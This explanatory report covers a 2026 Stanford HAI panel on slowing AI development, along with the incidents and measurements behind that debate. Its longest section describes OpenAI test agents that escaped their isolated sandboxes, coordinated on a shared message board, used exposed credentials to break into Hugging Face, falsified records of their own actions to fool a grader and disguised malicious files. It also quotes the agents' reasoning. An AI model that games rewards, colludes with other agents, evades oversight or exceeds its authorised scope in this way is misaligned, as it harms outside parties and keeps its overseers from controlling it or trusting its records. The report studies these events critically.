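# Can AI Development Be Slowed? The Stanford HAI Discussion of 2026

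## What was the Stanford discussion, and why was it held?

In September 2026 the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published a discussion in which three Stanford professors, Surya Ganguli, Diyi Yang and Rob Reich, considered whether anyone can slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and whether the industry should. HAI's executive director, Russell Wald, moderated. The recording is on YouTube, and Stanford HAI published the written account, *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, on September 22.

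Earlier that year, AI agents had got out of a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broken into another firm's systems. Agents are AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Ten days before HAI's article appeared, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic had asked the whole industry to slow down.

### The institute and the panel

HAI is a research institute at Stanford University. It publishes the AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field. Wald spoke at *Artificial Intelligence in 2025*, a Council on Foreign Relations meeting about the Index's 2025 findings. HAI also teaches policymakers and funds research. In November 2026, it gave seven teams a total of $3.5 million for work in medicine, science, law and education, according to the news listed with *AI's Future Is Still a Choice*, Stanford HAI's account of its fall conference.

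The speakers came from different fields. Ganguli is an associate professor of applied physics and Yang is an assistant professor of computer science. Reich is a professor of political science and an associate director of HAI, though he appears as a philosopher in the slides for Stanford University's *Generative AI* course. The mix suits the subject, which involves both the scientific question of what a group of AI models will do and the political question of how much risk to accept. It also made the discussion different from the one in the press at the time, where many of the most outspoken people worked for AI companies or had just left one.

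The discussion was part of "Prompt Response", a new series in which HAI wants to examine fast-moving AI news using evidence and several disciplines. HAI framed the discussion with four questions: whether AI systems can slip beyond human control, whether the industry should slow down, who decides how much risk is acceptable, and whether a "kill switch" exists. Researchers use the term "loss of control" for the first concern, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A kill switch here means any way of quickly stopping an AI system, or AI development, in an emergency.

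According to HAI's summary, the panelists thought that AI's abilities were growing faster than scientists' understanding of them. They also thought that competition between companies and between countries makes it hard to slow down. Slowing down would give scientists more time to catch up, but the competition is a reason to doubt that it will happen.

The panelists proposed several remedies: tests by independent outsiders, more openness about AI systems, designs that put safety first, oversight on the public's behalf, and much more money and staff for research into how AI behaves. Stanford HAI credits this list to the panelists jointly, so the three may not all support every item. None of the remedies is itself a slowdown. A company could submit to outside tests, publish the results and go on training at full speed. The remedies would slow development only if somebody had the power to hold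 a model back after a bad test result, or if the work took time and staff away from making models more capable.

### The eight weeks before

The public argument about slowing AI had grown quickly, and four events did most to shape it:

- July 28: Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the first day's count of signatories; it later reached 1,171.
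- August 26: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a forensic report as well.
- September 8: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in public.
- September 12: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

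Coxon's resignation did the most to bring the subject to people outside the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry altogether. He wrote that both companies were racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts.

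His case was narrower than that sentence suggests. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure around it, but he did not accuse either company of faking that work, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He argued that researchers inside the companies could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also held that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop this kind of AI. He was perhaps less careful on television, comparing AI development to the film *Terminator* in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*.

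A resignation letter is weak evidence about risk, since people leave jobs for many reasons and those who stay get less attention. But this one was hard to dismiss because Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science, wrote the next day that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". The 10% figure is only one well-placed researcher's personal judgement. His statement about the plan is stronger evidence, because it concerns the state of his own field. He and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether someone who sees it should keep working at the company.

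Politicians and executives took sides within days. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) sets this remark beside the calls for restraint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then supported US regulation and an agreement between the US and China. Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, described a growing rift in the industry. News broke on September 18, four days before HAI's article, that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed an order to explore a kill switch for AI. In AFP's *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'* (2026), Newsom said he was acting because Trump was doing nothing.

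### How developers build and use a frontier model

All these people wanted either to slow or to continue work on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers build a frontier model in stages, and each stage uses compute, the computing power needed to train or run AI models.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers gather an enormous amount of text and other data and have the model predict what comes next. Its guesses are random at first. After each batch, a program measures how far off the guesses were and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have made them better. Developers repeat this across trillions of words, using many thousands of chips. The model gains a good deal of knowledge this way, because grammar, facts, computer code and even some reasoning all help in predicting the next word. It can then continue almost any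 text, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

Later, in reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well. One common version starts with people rating the model's answers. In an example from *Concerns about AI*, a lesson from the online school DeepLearning.AI, the model fills the gap in a sentence about who "was a CEO", and people score the answers from one to five. "Man" and "woman" score high, "airplane" scores low, and a slur scores very low. Human scoring is expensive, so developers use those scores to train a second model, the reward model, which can score new answers automatically, as the lesson explains. They then adjust the original model towards answers that score highly. Tasks in mathematics and programming often need no human judge, because a program can check the final answer or run the code.

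Either way, the reward is a stand-in for what the developers want. At the Stanford discussion, Yang brought up reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the job. Researchers had documented it long before 2026. Similarly, a student who memorises last year's exam answers can score well without learning the subject, though the comparison doesn't imply that a model has a student's motives.

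Developers make an agent by connecting the trained model to tools and letting it run. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This loop can go on for hours. A company can also run hundreds of copies together and let them exchange messages, which is roughly the setup that worried the panel.

A company can have its agents do AI research. If that research produces more capable AI, which then does the research better, the result is recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that this had begun across the industry, and gave it as the first of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The second was the Hugging Face break-in.

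### Where a slowdown could take hold

A slowdown could target any of these stages. Pretraining is probably the easiest to observe from outside, since it needs very large data centers with specialized chips. A government could cap the compute used in a single training run, or restrict the chips. But such a cap would not limit reinforcement learning, which a developer can use to keep improving an existing model without another large pretraining run.

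Delaying a model's release is a more familiar step, and gives outsiders time to test the model. On its own, it does little to slow development, because the company can still use an unreleased model internally, including to design the next one.

The 2026 proposals differ most from older ones in their focus on that internal use. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their request concerns AI research done by AI and does not directly address chatbots. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These limits would require a developer to wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. Customers could still use the model in the meantime.

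### Pause, pacing and ban

People on all sides of the argument say "slow down" when they mean quite different things.

A pause is a complete but temporary stop to some kind of AI development. The best-known proposal for one is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Its signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the industry did not pause.

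Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei was explicit that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the November essay he went further and called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who answers him by showing that a pause would never hold has therefore refuted a position he doesn't take. (Whether pacing would hold any better is a fair question.)

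A ban forbids some kind of AI with no end date. The day after HAI's article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any human. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

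Each of these has a different weakness. A pause on large training runs is easy to state and comparatively easy to check, because a run of that size is either going on or it isn't, but somebody eventually has to decide that it is safe to resume. Pacing avoids that decision but requires an agreed measure of how fast is too fast, and a company that breaks the agreement will look much like one that is merely doing well. A ban on superintelligence depends almost entirely on the definition, since one that is too broad would also ban useful systems and one that is too narrow would let developers come very close to superintelligence. All three also depend on verification, which means checking that a company or country is keeping a commitment without trusting its word.

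The distinction also matters for interpreting public opinion. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, so the spread may reflect phrasing as much as any change in opinion, though all five polls found a majority. But someone who says AI is moving too fast could favor a six-month pause, a permanent ban, or just stricter testing, and the headline figures don't show which.

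HAI wrote in its article that competition between developers, and between the United States and China, makes "a simple pause increasingly difficult to imagine". That casts doubt on stopping development. The panelists found that slowing down is difficult, which is a weaker claim and leaves room for pacing. Wald began the discussion with the agents that had broken into Hugging Face.

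## What did groups of AI agents do that alarmed the panel?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing began exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Around 700 of them then helped break into Hugging Face. Each of the three Stanford professors saw a different problem in the case.

OpenAI published a detailed account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. METR and Redwood Research published another the same day, their joint *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and had transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem.

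### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to get a secret string of text, the "flag", and the instructions forbid any other route. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do and what safeguards it needs, so it left off some of the protections included in the versions its customers use.

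Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible for any agent to exploit in the required way. From July 7 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

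Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to work alone. The agents got around the controls that isolated them, set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into outside companies' systems.

### From a request for help to an attack

There had been warnings. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4, heavy activity by the agents crashed an internal server. Security staff blocked one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the messages. But according to OpenAI, the people leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed.

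On the evening of July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. One soon suggested a way to work out the flags without hacking the target, and another confirmed that it worked.

The agents could have stopped there, because OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was right. But some agents had found the research paper on ExploitGym online and inferred from it that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved.

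The agents targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find clues there about how the grader worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of July 11, hundreds of agents had joined the attack, and by early the next morning they had spread through several of the company's internal clusters.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably shut them down. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so nobody there could have ended it on purpose. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

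According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, agents in a separate test then came across keys left behind by the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and used them to gain administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### How the companies found out, and the damage

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, which had developed the models responsible. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company made it public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19. The company linked its models to the attack on July 20 and publicly admitted their role a day later. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, told a conference in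 August that staff had not realized their models had broken out until Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

When Hugging Face investigated, its staff tried to use leading commercial AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines.

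The known damage was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials to the company's messaging platform. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Such tampering would have been far more serious because it could have harmed everyone who used them. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

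OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The incident therefore slowed development at one company for a while.

OpenAI also conceded that it had not turned on its usual monitoring for these tests. It later calculated that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That may be an overestimate, because OpenAI had by then improved some of its monitoring with hindsight. Still, the calculation suggests that ordinary precautions would have caught this attack.

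### Reward hacking on a large scale

Yang placed the incident in a line of research on reward hacking. OpenAI illustrates the idea with a boat-racing game from about a decade earlier. The developers wanted an agent to finish the course but rewarded it for collecting targets along the way. It learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly, and never finished. The learning process had worked properly, but the developers had rewarded the wrong thing.

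More capable models find more elaborate shortcuts. OpenAI told one agent to recreate a software package, but the agent exploited an unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward. During a training run that fed into the research model, OpenAI found rising rates of this kind of complex cheating, which the training then reinforced. This largely explains why agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat.

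It does not explain why they helped each other. Yang was struck by the scale and complexity of the coordination, in which hundreds of agents worked together over an extended period. According to Stanford HAI, she thought it showed how little researchers understand the incentives that shape collective behavior.

The transcripts support her. One agent with a large remaining budget gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which passed on part of the work. Some agents ran experiments to get information for the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. An agent maximizing only its own score would have no reason to do that.

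Self-sacrifice may be too strong a term, though, because many of the volunteers had already seen a flag by improper means and expected the grader to fail them anyway. One that agreed to end its run early wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, allowing several motives for each. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check those labels closely.

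OpenAI says it had trained models to cooperate on some tasks, and that the habit carried over to settings where they were supposed to work alone. This explanation is plausible, but the outside investigators did not test it.

### The "physics of agents"

Ganguli thought that groups of models pose a different scientific problem from a single chatbot. He said interacting large language models (LLMs) create "an opportunity for whole new emergent properties". Emergent properties are those a group has but its members lack on their own. For example, a traffic jam can form without any driver wanting one.

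Several things the agents did on the message board could have alarmed the panel. They divided up the work, created personal mailboxes and agreed on words for claiming or blocking an action. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began to sign messages cryptographically. None of this was in their instructions. Their coordination sometimes failed, as some ignored requests to wait and others overwrote work that wasn't theirs.

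Ganguli suggested that we may need a new physics of agents. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, simulated more than 10,000 small communities of agents. In a typical run, 32 agents consider one question with two possible answers, either a mathematics problem or a political statement to agree or disagree with. Each agent has its own persona or expertise and has friendly or unfriendly ties to some of the others. Over eight rounds, the agents read their neighbors' messages, answer again and send a new message with one supporting reason.

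To predict what happens, the researchers borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use to explain how the atoms in a magnet line up. They define a quantity, the "energy", that measures the total social and personal pressure in a community:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σᵢ gᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is agent i's current answer, either +1 or −1. The tie Jᵢⱼ is +1 between friendly agents, −1 between unfriendly ones and 0 where there is no contact. The term gᵢ is the agent's own leaning on the question. Energy is low when agents agree with their friends, disagree with their opponents and follow their own leanings. The researchers assume that communities tend to drift towards low energy, with some randomness, and derive from this the chance that an agent answers +1 in the next round:

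P(sᵢ = +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−hᵢ)), where hᵢ = β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ

The number β is the strength of peer influence. An agent that leans against a proposal, with gᵢ = −1, would support it about 27% of the time if it had no neighbors. If β is 1 and the agent has three friendly neighbors who all support the proposal, hᵢ rises to 2 and the agent supports the proposal about 88% of the time, although its own leaning hasn't changed.

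This simple version predicted some models' agents barely better than chance. The researchers got much better results by letting friendly and unfriendly ties differ in strength and adding a general pull from any neighbor, friendly or not. The improved rule predicted an agent's next answer with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure that gives equal weight to changed and unchanged answers. Always predicting no change scores 50% on that measure. Accuracy fell to between 61% and 77% when the rule was used to forecast a whole run from the opening answers.

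Friendly ties brought agents' opinions together more strongly than unfriendly ties drove them apart, so groups usually came to agree. The agents also became more convinced as they talked. The researchers explain this with a "social temperature", a measure of how random the agents' choices are. Below a critical temperature, a small agreement tends to grow and then become fixed, while above it opinions stay scattered. All the communities they fitted their model to were below the critical temperature.

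Agreement can be useful, as it was on the mathematics problems, where groups moved from wrong answers to correct ones more often than the reverse. But on the political statements, communication shifted the groups' views rightward for three of the four models tested.

Other studies found similar problems. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, 2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or overturn its preferences, and that these effects change in unexpected ways as the group grows. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, 2026) concluded that aligning each agent does not guarantee that the group will be safe. If that holds up, a company could test a model one copy at a time, find nothing wrong and still have a problem when it runs a thousand copies.

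The Hugging Face case was similar. One agent held off running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its instructions did not cover this. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. A different agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in.

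But the equation is far from able to forecast such an attack. El and colleagues fix who talks to whom, give the agents no memory beyond the latest messages and leave the content of those messages out of the equation. At Hugging Face the content mattered a great deal, because a message could contain a working password. Even in the simulations, repeated runs with the same agents and the same question often ended differently, so the equation predicts the mix of outcomes better than any single outcome. Ganguli said the science of "LLM societies" is only beginning.

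### Whom did the agents deceive?

Reich was less worried by the coordination than by what looked like deliberate deception. Since there is no mature science of how frontier models behave, he said, "I think we have genuine cause for concern."

He was right that the agents tried to deceive. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which all seemed to be small tests.

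In every case of tampering that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agent's stated aim was to trick the automated grader. Agents also often wrote about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. The clearest examples of hiding from people were agents that gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions when they submitted them to Hugging Face. HAI's article describes the agents as aware that humans might detect them and as taking deceptive measures, which suggests a closer link between that awareness and the deception than the investigation found.

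A false record misleads its readers whatever the intent behind it. Platformer raised the prospect that future agents will succeed in altering their logs, and that people may then be unable to reconstruct an incident like this one. The investigators also found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none did. Scruples rarely changed what the agents did, though a few refused to take part and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it amounted to manipulating a real person.

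Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view. They did not catch it lying, but could not be sure they would have noticed if it had.

### Did the agents "go rogue"?

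Several commentators objected to how people described the agents' behavior. Ahmed (2026) asks in *‘Going rogue’* whether to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The computer scientist Cal Newport called the explanation for agent swarms "relatively mundane" in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*.

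Much of the record supports them. OpenAI chose a hacking test, gave the agents impossible tasks, left protections off and had trained the model in a way that reinforced cheating. When it later ran the test with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Human error also played a part in three cases of Anthropic's models hacking outside companies. Anthropic said that in each case a contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly allowed internet access during tests, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

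Mitchell's sentence leaves out that OpenAI asked the agents to attack one program through one flaw, not to attack another company. The agents' own reasoning shows that they could make this distinction. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." "Rogue" is misleading if it suggests that the agents had formed a grand plan of their own, but "it did what it was told" is also wrong.

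The choice of word matters less for safety than it may seem, because a system that ignores the limits of its instructions while chasing a test score can do real damage without any hostility towards people. The mundane explanation is still useful in practice because it directs attention to things developers can change, such as impossible tasks, badly chosen rewards and missing monitors.

### How common are such incidents?

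The Hugging Face attack was the most serious known case, but Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. Researchers documented over 15,000 edits by the agents to a German-language coding forum, going back to mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reported that OpenAI had known about the forum for weeks and kept quiet, later explaining that the episode resembled ones it had already shared.

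OpenAI then set up a framework for publishing incidents and released the first six reports in September, Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By October 16, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

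Those 19 cases are only those that one company found and chose to publish, so they are weak evidence of the true rate. Some cases took a long time to surface, so the cluster in May and June does not show that the problem faded after the summer. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

Future cases may be harder to count. Investigators could piece together the Hugging Face attack largely because the agents had written out their reasoning as they went. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, in OpenAI's tests of its newer Astra model, the chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehavior.

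## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. Outside assessors estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. But people still direct the research there, and models have done badly when researchers asked them to invent a training method on their own.

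Stanford HAI lists recursive self-improvement among the subjects that Ganguli, Yang and Reich examined. It is relevant to the panel's view that AI's abilities are growing faster than the science needed to understand them. If AI helps more with building models than with studying them, that gap will widen faster.

### From Good's argument to today's loop

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described this idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design an even better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the passage and credits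 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularizing the newer term "recursive self-improvement".

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because his premises imply that each machine can improve on the last but not by how much. If every generation gains half as much as the one before, the total (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...) never exceeds twice the first gain. An explosion requires each gain in ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Much of the dispute in 2026 is therefore about rates of improvement, which Good had no way to measure.

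Good also started from a machine that beats people at everything, while today's developers use models that do only parts of the job. In a typical round, a researcher might think of a change to the way a model learns and ask an agent to write the code. The agent launches a small training run, fixes whatever breaks and reports the results. The researcher decides which results to believe and which ideas to test in a larger run. The successful ideas go into the next model, which can then do the same tasks better. Models can also create data to train their successors.

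AI systems also increasingly write the tests and check the code, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). In May, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. People can also hand over longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Import AI reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 40 minutes for the best model of 2024 and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

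All this is partial automation. To develop AI without people, AI would also have to choose the research questions, judge the evidence and decide what goes into the next model. There are many stages in between. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. A company with a 5 for fixing code and a 1 for choosing what to work on could still develop AI faster than it used to.

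### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

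The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' results on many tests onto one scale. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

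The estimate depends a lot on the method. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons for that lower number: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Including unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that these models also make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and then returned to its old pace. Someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

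None of this shows that AI caused the speed-up. Progress had accelerated before, when developers introduced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI noted that developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer at about that time, so that acceleration could be explained without AI research assistants. METR likewise thinks that other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

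But companies also use compute to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this brings AI's share below 50%. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

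With compute fixed, a company would need about 3.5 times as much research labor to double its pace. If it also doubled its research compute, it would need only twice the labor. The size of AI's contribution therefore depends on how much extra compute Anthropic gave its researchers. It also depends on how one divides the credit between AI and compute, since Anthropic may have bought some of that compute only because AI had made its researchers faster.

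Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that the company's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. That reason is believable, and METR took no payment from Anthropic, but readers still have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

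News reports simplified the finding. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, without mentioning that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks. A model may improve quickly at problems with checkable answers and slowly at everything else.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

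In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version of its report that exceeding a factor of 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the public wording suggested a precision that Anthropic didn't have.

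METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models could plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. In an amended filing to investors on November 10, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

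### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, in which a model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the piece that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct next piece)

Perplexity is another way to express the same thing. It equals e raised to the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

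In November OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

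The second line covers less than a year, so a handful of models determine its slope. The sharp drop could also have happened without help from AI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once. If gw is right, the line should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a real feedback loop should keep it steep. The data published so far are too recent to tell which is happening.

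Even if the loss keeps falling seven times as fast as before, models' usefulness won't necessarily grow seven times as fast. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss can therefore miss large gains that come after pretraining.

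The numbers are still valuable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company published them, even though this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", because the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his explanation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and agrees that loss is a good candidate for such a measure.

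### Could models invent a training method alone?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a much harder task, which Epoch AI set for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each model had to invent a technique for the later stages of training, with 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

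On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers allowed for the extra time and excluded improvements that broke the task's limits. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen's full report puts Fable 5 at 2%, while the shorter account says only that Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance.

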